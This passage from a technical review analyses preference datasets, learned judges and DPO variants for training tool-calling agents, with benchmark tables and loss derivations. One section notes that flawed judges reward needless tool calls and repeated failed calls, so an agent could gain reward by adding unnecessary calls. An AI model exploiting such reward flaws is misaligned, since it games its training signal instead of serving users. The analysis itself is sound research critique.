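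That gap overstates the problem for BFCL, because most of it came from datasets that BFCL's checker was not designed for. On BFCL's own single-turn tasks, the two checkers accepted 84.1% and 86.7%. The flexible checker may also be too lenient. It accepts phrases that a language model represents similarly, so it could accept a flight from Oslo to Lisbon in place of one from Lisbon to Oslo. Still, the comparison is a reason for caution in applying one set of matching rules to tools from many sources, as TOUMAII does.

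Timing can also cause false rejections. In the first Lisbon example, the recorded agent requested the forecast and the temperature together, while Granite requested only the forecast. Pötzsch and colleagues describe the second call as omitted, but an agent normally gets another turn after a tool replies, and Granite might have requested the temperature then. Even with the right forecast length, its response would have scored only 0.57. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for evaluating agents, treats this as a difference in turn structure and notes that making independent calls one after another can be correct. Sending calls together when the reference makes them one after another is riskier, because the second call cannot use the result of the first.

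*AuditKIT* also offers looser comparisons. A developer can require every argument to match, allow extra arguments, or check only the function name. A task can list several acceptable sequences of calls, which reduces false rejections when somebody knows the alternatives in advance. But nobody is likely to write them out for 1.5 million trajectories.

A language model could judge equivalence instead. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that gives "NYC" and "New York" as an example of equivalent values. This could go wrong in the Lisbon conversation, because "Lisbon" and "Lisboa" are the same city but the forecast tool doesn't recognise "Lisbon". The prompt includes the user's request, the schema and the two calls, but no earlier tool results, so the judge would not see the error message.

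Learned judges also reject correct values. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on individual argument values. All seven accepted correct default values less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, by 14 to 51 percentage points, even though the schema they were given stated the default. Adding a separately written explanation of what the value should be greatly increased acceptance. A judge like these would probably still undervalue the Bitcoin call that relies on defaults.

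Running both calls is more direct. *ComplexFuncBench* (2025) first looks for an exact match, then compares the API's responses to the two calls, and also uses GPT-4o to judge equivalence. Comparing responses would answer the "USD" question for that service. But Toucan contains results only for the recorded calls. To check the rejected calls, Pötzsch and colleagues would have had to run millions of new ones, some of which might send messages or change data.

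The reference can also be wrong. In the first Lisbon pair, the chosen response contains the call with "Lisbon" that the tool then rejects. The filter kept it because the conversation as a whole succeeded. Benchmarks have similar errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but was marked as failing because the reference total of $1,628 included the cancelled reservations.

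Some of these errors do more harm in training than others. If "USD" and "usd" both work, teaching the model to prefer "usd" does very little harm. Teaching it to copy a call that failed is worse. Penalizing it for making one call at a time could also do harm in tasks where the second call depends on the first.

### The test on Granite-4.1-3B

Pötzsch and colleagues compared TOUMAII with the training data from ToolRM, a project on learned judges of tool calls. They took four separate slices of up to 50,000 pairs from each dataset and trained a fresh copy of Granite-4.1-3B on each slice. All eight runs used the same settings, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a loss that gave equal weight to DPO and SFT. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones.

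The table gives accuracy on BFCL v4 in per cent, averaged over the four slices.

| Test | Untrained | ToolRM data | TOUMAII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 37.8 | 36.0 | 37.0 |
| Single-turn calls, standard | 87.0 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| Single-turn calls, live | 76.5 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Multi-turn tasks | 23.0 | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| Memory | 33.6 | 28.3 | 34.7 |
| Irrelevance detection | 76.0 | 77.0 | 67.5 |

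Training on either dataset lowered the model's overall score. All four TOUMAII runs scored higher than all four ToolRM runs, although the closest two differed by only 0.01 points. The best TOUMAII run reached 37.58, just below the untrained model's 37.76.

TOUMAII's net loss of 0.75 points in the overall score combines a gain on agentic tasks with losses in irrelevance detection and multi-turn tasks. BFCL v4 weights agentic tasks (web search and memory) at 40%, multi-turn tasks at 30%, and standard calls, live calls and hallucination at 10% each, according to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation tool that includes the benchmark. These weights reproduce the published totals if irrelevance detection is the hallucination score. On that assumption, the fall in irrelevance detection lowers the overall score by 0.84 points, which is more than the net loss. The multi-turn fall lowers it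 by another 0.54 points, but the gain on agentic tasks offsets this almost exactly.

TOUMAII's lead of about one point over the ToolRM data comes mostly from memory tasks, where the ToolRM data hurt performance. Another 0.3 points of the lead come from web search. Pötzsch and colleagues say they excluded that test because it needs external services, but the totals match only if its scores of 1% to 3% are included. The lead is therefore weak evidence that TOUMAII teaches better tool calls in general. The live score is more relevant, and TOUMAII beat both the untrained model and the ToolRM data on it in all four runs. However, its gain over the untrained model was about one more correct answer in a hundred.

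BFCL's grading adds uncertainty. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 200 BFCL v4 verdicts on a different model, and the experts disagreed with 40. In multi-turn tasks, BFCL sometimes failed an agent over punctuation or over details of the final state unrelated to the request. Such errors affect every model in the comparison, but they make differences of one or two points harder to interpret.

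### Why the model stopped declining

Irrelevance detection measures whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none fits. The score fell to between 65.8% and 69.2% in all four TOUMAII runs but stayed close to its original level with the ToolRM data. Pötzsch and colleagues attribute the drop to TOUMAII's lack of irrelevance examples, which leads the trained model to favour calling a tool over abstaining.

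Besides leaving abstention out, the pairs probably discourage it. The chosen response always contains a call, while many of the rejected responses, especially from the smallest generator, contain only text. Training on such pairs directly lowers the probability of answering without a tool. In one example, a user asks for average temperatures in Tokyo during the week of a trip next month. The smallest Granite model replies that it has no access to weather data and scores 0, while the chosen response calls a weather tool. That tool takes a city but no date, so it may not have been able to supply the temperatures either.

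The omission arises because the pipeline accepts only reference responses with at least one call. Laskar and colleagues found that 56% of the examples in their version of ToolACE need no tool call, but Pötzsch and colleagues' preference dataset, also built from ToolACE, excludes all such examples. Including them would be an obvious first step, though the scoring would need a rule for references without calls. Laskar and colleagues' reward, for example, gives credit for correctly making no call.

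The same bias may explain much of the multi-turn decline. In some of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, a necessary function is missing at first, and the model has to recognise that it cannot act yet. TOUMAII lowered accuracy on these tasks from 20.0% to 15.8%, while the ToolRM data raised it to 21.5%. These tasks account for more than half of TOUMAII's multi-turn decline.

Training on short contexts is another possible cause, though probably not the main one. Pötzsch and colleagues dropped every example longer than 2,048 tokens, a limit that covers the conversation, the tool list and the response. Examples with long conversations or many tools are the most likely to exceed it, so the test left out part of what makes TOUMAII unusual. But if short contexts were the main cause, scores on the long-context tasks should have fallen the most. With TOUMAII they fell by only 0.9 points, from 24.5% to 23.6%.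 Training on the ToolRM data under the same limit lowered them by 3.9 points.

### What the experiment leaves open

Each run used at most 50,000 pairs, or about 1% of TOUMAII's 4.5 million, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of the full dataset. The pairs are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because the same recorded call can appear in up to six pairs, once for each generator.

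Most of the rejected calls also came from models other than the one being trained. Granite-4.1-3B produced about 13% of the rejected responses in the full dataset, whereas TTPA took all of its errors from the model it then trained. Pötzsch and colleagues could have tested whether this matters by training Granite only on pairs containing its own mistakes.

Like ToolPrefer-LLaMA and TTPA, TOUMAII did not include a run trained only with SFT on the chosen calls. This matters more here because SFT made up half of the loss, and Cho and colleagues warned that an SFT term can dominate DPO. Imitating the chosen calls could alone have produced the better live score and the greater tendency to call tools.

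## ToolRM: learned judges of tool calls

TOUMAII's scoring needs a reference call, which isn't available when an agent is running. A learned judge is a model trained to assess a call using only the request, the tool list and the conversation. It can choose between candidate calls while an agent is running, select training examples, or supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

Two separate projects released judges named ToolRM in 2025 (RM stands for reward model). IBM Research released the first in September, and it gives each call a score. A team from Alibaba's Qwen group, the University of Macau and other institutions released the second, the agentic ToolRM, in October. It compares two responses, writes an assessment of them and picks one.

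### IBM's ToolRM: a score for each call

In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) started from open datasets of requests with known correct calls. They replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings, because models might have memorised these popular datasets. They then had 11 open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, answer the requests, and paired each correct call with one answer that differed from it. This produced 180,000 pairs: 85,000 from single-turn requests, 85,000 from longer conversations and 10,000 from requests that the agent lacks the means or information to serve. Those 10,000 may be why Granite kept its ability to decline requests when Pötzsch and colleagues trained it on this data.

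To make the judge, Agarwal and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models and replaced the last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number $r$. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma(r_+ - r_-) + \eta\,(r_+ + r_-)^2$$

where $r_+$ is the score of the correct call and $r_-$ that of the wrong one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss behind DPO, except that the reward is now the model's direct output instead of a ratio of probabilities. It depends only on the difference, so scores of 1.2 and −0.8 give the same value (0.127) as scores of 11.2 and 9.2. The second term keeps the scores centred on zero. With $\eta$ at 0.01, it adds 0.002 in the first case and 4.16 in the second.

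The result is an outcome reward model, which assesses the finished call. *ToolPRM* (2025) instead describes a judge that scores the steps within a single call. In one sample input for IBM's judge, a user asks about the diabetes risk of someone 5 feet 10 inches tall, and the call gives the height as 68 inches. A program with a reference would catch this error by comparing two numbers, but the judge has to calculate that the height should be 70 inches.

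### FC-RewardBench and its easy mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues also built FC-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge ranks a correct call above a wrong one. It contains 1,500 single-turn requests from BFCL, each with BFCL's own answer and a wrong call from one of 25 models. The most common mistakes are wrong parameter values (650), wrong function names (403) and the wrong number of calls (245).

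The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of IBM's judge beat every other judge in the comparison. Six large language models, with 70 to 685 billion parameters, chose between two calls presented in random order. All six exceeded 80% accuracy, but IBM's 1.5-billion-parameter judge beat one of them, gpt-oss-120b. Eight general reward models, trained mainly on written answers, were inconsistent and mostly did worse.

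The choice of wrong calls probably inflates these results. Of the 1,500 wrong calls, 687 came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model whose mistakes are often easy to spot. IBM's judge had a further advantage because 1,088 came from models that had also supplied wrong calls for its training, so it may have learned to recognise those models' typical output as well as their errors.

FC-RewardBench scores seem to predict how useful a judge is. Agarwal and colleagues had 11 reward models each pick the best of 32 calls, and the models' accuracy correlated with these scores at 0.84 on average. Three of the 11 were versions of ToolRM, so some of the correlation may only reflect that ToolRM does well on both.

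### Choosing calls and training data

The most direct use of a judge's score is to pick the best of several samples. The table gives BFCL v3 accuracy in per cent, first for each model's ordinary answer and then for the answer that IBM's 14-billion-parameter judge scored highest out of 32 samples. The xLAM models are specialised for tool calls.

| Model | Overall | Live single-turn calls | Multi-turn tasks |
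|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.7 → 61.1 | 71.4 → 80.0 | 10.3 → 14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 → 67.1 | 80.1 → 83.0 | 26.4 → 31.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.2 → 70.6 | 82.8 → 84.2 | 38.3 → 39.6 |
| xLAM-2-8B | 71.1 → 72.5 | 67.8 → 72.5 | 67.0 → 61.6 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 76.3 → 76.5 | 75.4 → 77.4 | 65.3 → 63.3 |

Small models gain the most from the judge. On five other benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the ordinary answers of Qwen3-32B. But it made the xLAM models worse at multi-turn tasks, possibly because it was trained on mistakes in single responses, which show little about how a call affects later steps. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding the state of the tools and environment to its training.

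The judge is also biased towards making a call. With Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced total single-turn errors from 742 to 573, but errors on requests that no valid call could fulfill rose from 185 to 210.

To filter training data, Agarwal and colleagues had the judge score 16,000 demonstrations, then trained Llama-3.1-8B by SFT on the highest-scoring half. Average accuracy on six tests was 62.5%, compared with 61.0% for the full set, 58.4% for a random half and 54.0% without this training. The entire lead over the full set comes from two tests in the API-Bank benchmark, where training on the full set made the model worse than it was before training. Gains and losses on the other four tests cancel out. Filtering therefore seems to have prevented damage more than it improved the model's skills. Ranking the demonstrations also assumes that scores are comparable across requests, which a loss based on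 score differences does not guarantee.

### The agentic ToolRM: a choice between two

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, built their pairs from seven open datasets. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to each recorded conversation, and a program scored each response against the recorded one, much as in TOUMAII. The researchers dropped conversations where every response was perfect, because there was nothing to compare. They also dropped those where no response was perfect, because the conversation or its reference might be faulty. Any two responses to a remaining conversation could form a pair if their scores differed. A chosen response may therefore contain errors, whereas in IBM's pairs it is always the reference.

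They selected 30,000 pairs from this pool, favouring complex calls and balancing the data sources and the sizes of the score gaps. A judge trained on these pairs reached 71.9% on their benchmark, compared with 67.2% for one trained on 30,000 random pairs.

Li and colleagues first trained a pointwise judge, which assesses one response at a time, to predict the program's scores. It learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls. They switched to a pairwise judge, which reads the conversation, two responses in random order and a list of criteria, then reasons about the responses and names the better one. GRPO trains this judge by sampling eight judgements per pair and giving each a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. This method needs no example critiques, but it doesn't check the judge's critiques, so a bad argument for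 the right choice earns full reward.

Their attempt to fit absolute scores failed, but that doesn't show that pointwise judging is a mistake. IBM's judge is also pointwise, since it scores each call without seeing the other, though it learned from comparisons.

A pointwise score doesn't depend on the order of the candidates, and it can be low for all of them. A pairwise judge can compare small differences directly, but it must pick a winner even if both calls are bad, and its choice may depend on which call comes first. Comparing every pair of 16 candidates also takes 120 runs, while scoring each one takes 16.

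*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a training method in which a judge compares every pair of attempts at a task, giving 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Each attempt's total becomes its reward in GRPO. The project's pointwise judge could only label attempts as appropriate or inappropriate, so it would treat two appropriate attempts alike even if only one based its answer on what the tools returned.

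### A harder test with a stricter rule

Li and colleagues considered FC-RewardBench too easy for strong judges and too narrow, because it has only single-turn tasks. Their benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, uses wrong responses from seven strong models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also adds multi-turn tasks from BFCL. For these, the judge looks at the turn where a model went wrong and compares all the model's calls in that turn with the reference calls.

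The published percentages imply that 495 of the 2,983 pairs are multi-turn. Another 1,283 come from live single-turn requests with several functions available, so this category has the most weight in the overall score. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Method | Overall | Multi-turn | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Pairwise | 64.2 | 41.0 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | Pairwise | 57.6 | 33.5 | 25 |
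| The same model as agentic ToolRM | Pairwise | 71.9 | 52.1 | 25 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Pointwise | 70.2 | 59.8 | 50 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Pointwise | 71.2 | 61.2 | 50 |

The last column matters because the two methods are scored differently. A pairwise judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed, and must pick the correct response both times. A judge that guesses at random succeeds a quarter of the time. One that always picks the first response scores zero, though it would score about 50% on FC-RewardBench, which shows each pair once in random order. A pointwise judge only has to give the correct response the higher score, so guessing scores 50% on either benchmark.

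Li and colleagues take the strong results of the two pointwise models as a sign that such judges may transfer better to tool calls without special training. This is hard to tell because the models were scored under different rules. Claude's 41.0% on multi-turn tasks means its accuracy averaged over the two orders was between 41% and 70.5%, a range that includes both pointwise scores. The apparent drop from over 80% on FC-RewardBench also comes partly from the stricter rule, not only from mistakes that are harder to spot.

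The comparison before and after training is fairer, because the rule stays the same. The gain of 14.3 points is large, though the results don't show how much of it comes from recognising better calls and how much from giving the same answer when the order changes. The comparison leaves out IBM's judge, so it doesn't show which ToolRM is better.

Training the judge brought smaller gains when its critiques were used to revise tool calls. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on another benchmark, ACEBench, rose by 11.4 points when it revised its own calls after reading the trained judge's critiques, and by 9.4 points with the untrained judge's. Training also shortened the judge's average output from 3,211 tokens to 1,111. The published version, *ToolRM* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), raises the largest accuracy gain to 17.9 points and includes pointwise judges in the family. It also reports that the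 judge supports reinforcement learning of agents. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* describes a judge that rewards each call separately during such training, so that a wrong final answer doesn't count against correct calls.

### Does the judge learn more than matching?

In principle, a learned judge can accept a valid alternative, read a free-text argument for its meaning and consider an earlier error message. But the labels in both projects come from matching, so some of them are probably false rejections like those in TOUMAII. The agentic ToolRM's scoring program ignores capitalization, but it still counts an omitted default value as an error.

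The benchmarks share the weakness, because they rely on BFCL to decide which calls are wrong. If a call labelled wrong is actually acceptable, a judge gets no credit for rating it as acceptable. Using strong models to generate the calls may make this worse. A 0.5-billion-parameter model that departs from the reference has usually made a mistake, but Claude or GPT-4o is more likely to have produced another acceptable call. Label noise may therefore account for some of TRBench-BFCL's difficulty.

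The agentic ToolRM's improvement on multi-turn tasks, from 33.5% to 52.1%, is the best evidence that it learned to do more than match calls. BFCL grades those tasks by their results and final state, whereas the judge's training labels came from comparing individual calls.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with doubtful labels more directly. Three language models judged whether the chosen action in each pair was strictly better, and their verdicts agreed with people's 96% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. The benchmark has 984 pairs of single actions, and many open models struggled to exceed 55% on it. Of the judges trained for the study, those trained by SFT lost 14% to 20% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, while one trained with GRPO improved on such data too, which supports the training method behind the agentic ToolRM.

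### Judging whole attempts

Plan-RewardBench, the newest benchmark, tests judges on complete attempts, including what the tools returned. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built it from 1,171 pairs that cover planning, recovery from errors, requests that no tool can serve and requests the agent should refuse. To keep judges from relying on style, they paired attempts of similar length and made some rejected attempts by slightly editing the text of a good one without changing its tool calls. A panel of language models labeled the pairs. Two people who judged 291 of the pairs largely agreed with each other, but the published figures don't show how often they agreed with the panel.

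Wang and colleagues average the results from the two orders instead of requiring both to be right, so guessing earns 50% with either method. Scored this way, the best judge, Qwen-Plus, was right 70.0% of the time, and the best pointwise judge, a 70-billion-parameter model, was close behind at 69.2%.

The judges' mistakes would reward bad behavior in training. The judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that simply answered the question, so an agent could earn more reward by adding unnecessary calls. They also gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. When a user changed the request midway, weaker judges still rewarded agents for completing the original plan.

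Accuracy also fell sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than chance. This result probably comes from few pairs, since the average attempt is under 7,000 tokens in every category. By contrast, in attempts with more than 30 turns, language-model judges averaged 65.8% accuracy and pointwise reward models 52.0%.

Even an imperfect judge can help an agent choose among its attempts. Wang and colleagues sampled four attempts per task from Qwen3-32B on BFCL v4. The first attempt scored 48.7% overall, and the one Qwen-Plus chose scored 55.1%. A perfect judge would have reached 61.5%, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain. A weak judge, which was right 50.7% of the time on Plan-RewardBench, reached only 49.4%, about the same as picking at random.

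## Agentic-DPO: the expert's action against the model's own mistake

Agentic-DPO, a method from July 2026, uses recordings of expert agents and needs no judge. The expert's action at each step is the chosen output. The rejected action always comes from the model in training, and new samples replace the old ones as that model changes. TOUMAII also treats recorded calls as the chosen outputs, but most of its rejected calls come from other models.

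Agentic-DPO's developers tested it on Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. On customer-service tasks, it did about as well as online reinforcement learning and used much less compute per training step. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the preference pairs.

### From a recorded action to a pair

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the model by SFT on the expert's actions. This is the warm-up.
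2. At each state in the recordings, sample four actions from the current model.
3. Discard any action that a program can't parse, and any that is equivalent to the expert's.
4. Take the most probable remaining action as the rejected output.
5. Train on the resulting pairs with a DPO loss plus an SFT term for the expert's action.
6. Sample again from the updated model and repeat, for five rounds in total.

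Suppose the expert searched for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 April, and the model produces these four samples (the log-probabilities are invented):

| Sampled action | Log-probability | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 3 April | −0.8 | Discarded, same as the expert's |
| Search for 4 March | −1.1 | Becomes the rejected output |
| Ask if the date is flexible | −2.6 | Unused, because it is less probable |
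| Search for 3 April, final bracket missing | −3.9 | Discarded, can't be parsed |

If all four samples match the expert's action, the state produces no pair. Nobody has to run the sampled actions, so this stage needs no working tools or simulated customer.

Unlike TTPA, Agentic-DPO can catch errors that the model makes with confidence, because such an error will almost certainly be among the samples and the recording supplies the right action.

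Two studies of other tasks support using the model's own mistake as the rejected action. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer questions that require web research. The agent answered 49.5% of 103 test questions correctly when the good actions in its training pairs came from a stronger model and the bad ones came from the agent itself. It scored 46.6% when both actions came from the stronger model, and 42.7% when both came from the agent. The difference between 49.5% and 46.6% is only three questions.

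In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), the rejected outputs were random wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions. DPO scored 8 and 14 points below SFT with two models, but 7 points above it with a third. The paper attributes the two poor results to rejected answers that were too arbitrary to teach a capable model much. It did not test plausible wrong answers for comparison.

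One plausible mistake per state seems to be enough. In tests with the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy was higher with two to four samples than with one, then levelled off. The benefit of repeated sampling depended on model size. The smallest model improved over several rounds before it began to overfit, while the largest did best after one round.

### A very small β

For an expert action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$ in state $s$, the loss is

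$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_{\text{eff}}\big(\Delta(a^+)-\Delta(a^-)\big)\Big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)$$

where $\Delta$ is again the change in log-probability since the reference model, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ depends on the length of the longer action in tokens:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{0.008}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|,|a^-|)}}$$

If the longer action has 25 tokens, the square root is 5 and $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.0016. At 100 tokens it is 0.0008.

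Dividing by the square root of the length only partly corrects for length. If the changes in each token's log-probability are independent noise, their sum grows with the square root of the length, and the division cancels that growth. But if training shifts every token's log-probability in the same direction, the sum grows in proportion to the length, so long actions still produce larger margins. Both actions in a pair also share one coefficient, so a difference in length between them can still affect the margin, unlike in DiaTool-DPO.

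A $\beta$ of 0.0016 is far below the 0.1 or 0.5 common in other projects. The margin in the introduction's example was 0.07 with $\beta$ at 0.1, and would be 0.0011 with $\beta$ at 0.0016. A margin of 1 would require a difference of 625 between the two log-ratios.

With margins this close to zero, every pair keeps almost the same weight, so DPO's weighting no longer provides its usual protection against degeneration. Agentic-DPO relies on the SFT term for that protection instead.

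The SFT term also dominates the loss. Agentic-DPO's developers estimate that the preference term's gradient is about an order of magnitude smaller at the start. Their estimate uses 0.008, so dividing by length makes the preference term even weaker.

### Why the two terms agree at first

The developers also prove that the two terms initially push in the same direction, under simplified conditions. They treat the model as having one adjustable score, or logit, for each possible action in a state, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the vector of initial probabilities and $q$ a vector with 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the scores is

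$$\pi_{\text{ref}} - q$$

For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is $\beta/2$ times a vector with 1 for the rejected action and −1 for the expert's. The factor of one half appears because the margin starts at zero and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. If the rejected action is a random sample from the model, the average of this gradient is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q)$$

At the first update, the gradient of DPO with random samples is the SFT gradient multiplied by a constant, so it has the same effect as SFT at a lower learning rate.

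The table shows how each loss would change the scores in a state with three possible actions. Its two DPO columns leave out the factor $\beta/2$.

| Action | Initial probability | SFT | DPO, random sample | DPO, most probable mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wrong date | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Ask a question | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

SFT already lowers the score of the wrong date the most, although that action does not appear in its loss. The last column is closest to what Agentic-DPO does. Because Agentic-DPO discards matches and picks the most probable mistake, its gradient no longer points in exactly the same direction as SFT's. The developers prove only that the two gradients never conflict at the start, meaning that a small step along the combined gradient makes the expert's action more probable.

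This result is reassuring about the first update, but it no longer applies once the model has moved away from the reference. A real network also has no separate score for each action, so the proof doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

### Separating the decision from the format

An expert's action and the model's own sample can differ in style as well as in the decision. The expert may write arguments in a different order or use a layout from another model family. Preference training could then teach the model to prefer the expert's style, even when the two actions reflect the same skill.

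The rules of probability separate these effects. An action's probability is the probability of the decision (which tool to call, with which values) multiplied by the probability of writing that decision in a particular way. Taking logarithms splits the change for each action into two parts, $\Delta_{\text{dec}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{form}}$, so the margin becomes

$$\beta\big[\Delta_{\text{dec}}(a^+)-\Delta_{\text{dec}}(a^-)\big] + \beta\big[\Delta_{\text{form}}(a^+)-\Delta_{\text{form}}(a^-)\big]$$

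DPO increases the sum and doesn't distinguish between the parts.

As a remedy, Agentic-DPO presents the same decisions in four formats: the original, one with a different call layout, one with renamed tools, and one with both changes. For example, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` becomes `lookup_customer_by_name_zip` in both the tool list and the expert's call, so the correct decision stays the same.

Suppose the decision part of the difference (before multiplying by $\beta$) is 0.3 in every format, while the format part is +0.9 in the original format and −0.7, +0.4 and −0.5 in the other three. In the original format, the total is 1.2, and the format part makes up three-quarters of it. Averaged over the four formats, the format part falls to 0.025. The tiny $\beta$ helps because it gives the pairs nearly equal weights, so their combined effect is close to a simple average.

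This removes only the differences that change from one format to another. If the expert always fills in optional arguments and the model leaves them out, that difference remains in all four versions. The developers didn't measure the two parts separately, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

Agentic-DPO also varies the history in some examples by inserting a wrong call before the expert's action, along with an error message and a sentence in which the agent recognises the failure. In one case the agent looks up a product when it should look up an order, gets no results, and then makes the expert's call.

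### How much comes from the preferences?

The developers removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench. They appear to have scored individual actions by whether they matched the expert's, so these percentages are not comparable with the pass rates reported for ToolPrefer-LLaMA. In the last column, the prompts have changes such as reordered arguments, irrelevant text or extra tools. "Multi-format SFT" includes the four formats and the inserted mistakes.

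| Training | Original prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 52.3 |
| Multi-format SFT | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Agentic-DPO without warm-up | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Agentic-DPO without the SFT term | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Agentic-DPO without added formats or mistakes | 88.0 | 76.6 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 |

On the original prompts, the full method scores 33.8 points higher than plain SFT. Multi-format SFT, which has no rejected examples, accounts for 26.3 of those points, and the preference stage adds the other 7.5. But Agentic-DPO still reaches 88.0% without the extra formats and inserted mistakes, and adding them contributes only 2.9 points more. The two changes seem to correct many of the same errors, so how much each one contributes depends on which is added first.

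The extra formats matter more on altered prompts, where they and the inserted mistakes together raise the score by 8.9 points. This gain fits the idea that the formats stop the model from learning style, but practice with varied prompts could also have caused it by making the model more flexible.

Removing the SFT term lowers the score to 72.5%, below the 83.4% of multi-format SFT. Gemma3-4B shows the same pattern, scoring 62.5% without the term and 72.4% after multi-format SFT. Preference training on its own therefore seems to have undone part of what the warm-up taught. Likelihood displacement or the nearly constant push on every pair could explain this.

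These comparisons lack an important control: a run with the same rounds but only the SFT term. After the warm-up, the full method trains on the expert's actions for several more rounds, through an SFT term much stronger than the preference term. The control would show how much of the final 7.5 points comes from the rejected actions.

Training without warm-up reduced the model's score from 45.2% to zero, even though the SFT term was still there to teach the right format. According to the developers, the model's samples drifted into text that the program couldn't parse. Gemma3-4B also scored zero. The procedure clearly fails without warm-up, but it is hard to tell from these scores how much warm-up is necessary.

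The published scores on altered prompts are also inconsistent. Multi-format SFT averages about 61% in a separate breakdown by type of change but 81.1% in the table above, although both describe the same model at the same level of difficulty. Scores in the breakdown varied by more than 20 points between runs, so one or more runs may have failed. The preference stage adds about 4 points on altered prompts if the table is right, or about 26 if the breakdown is right.

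### Customer-service tasks

The retail half of τ-bench is a better test of an agent because the agent can succeed without copying the expert's steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| Multi-format SFT | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
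| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

The extra formats account for little of the improvement here. At 9 billion parameters, they add 2.1 points to plain SFT, and the preference stage adds another 17.6. The missing control matters too, because better imitation can achieve a lot without rejected actions. Dynamic fine-tuning, a variant of SFT that gives less weight to demonstrated tokens to which the model assigns low probability, reaches 33.0%.

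At that size ETO, which compares whole attempts, scored slightly below SFT. Its scores had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across runs, so some runs probably failed badly while others did well. The developers attribute this to the high variance of learning from whole attempts. At the two smaller sizes, ETO was stable and beat every form of SFT, and Agentic-DPO led it by 6 or 7 points. That lead is a fairer estimate of the difference between the two methods than the 20 points at 9 billion parameters.

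Other evidence also suggests ETO can be unstable. In experiments by Li and colleagues, ETO raised accuracy from 35.9% to 38.9%. But when they repeated the training on new attempts, accuracy on the easiest questions fell below the SFT model's by the third round.

Agentic-DPO's 1.4-point lead over GRPO in the retail domain at 9 billion parameters is too small to mean much. The domain has 115 tasks, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, so the lead is equivalent to fewer than two tasks. At the smaller sizes, the lead was about 3 points.

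Agentic-DPO has a clearer advantage over GRPO in training time per step. An Agentic-DPO step takes 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step takes 13.6 times as long because GRPO has to run whole conversations with a simulated customer for each update. The developers attribute the 1.6 figure to processing two actions per step, which suggests that it leaves out the time spent sampling new mistakes between rounds. Total training time also depends on how many steps each method needs.

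These scores are all surprisingly low. Qwen reports 79.1% for the 9-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, nearly double its score here after training. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports 63.8% for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench's airline tasks, while Agentic-DPO's developers measured 14.5% on retail tasks. The benchmark versions differ, but airline tasks were harder than retail ones for GPT-4o in 2024, so the choice of domain probably doesn't explain the gap.

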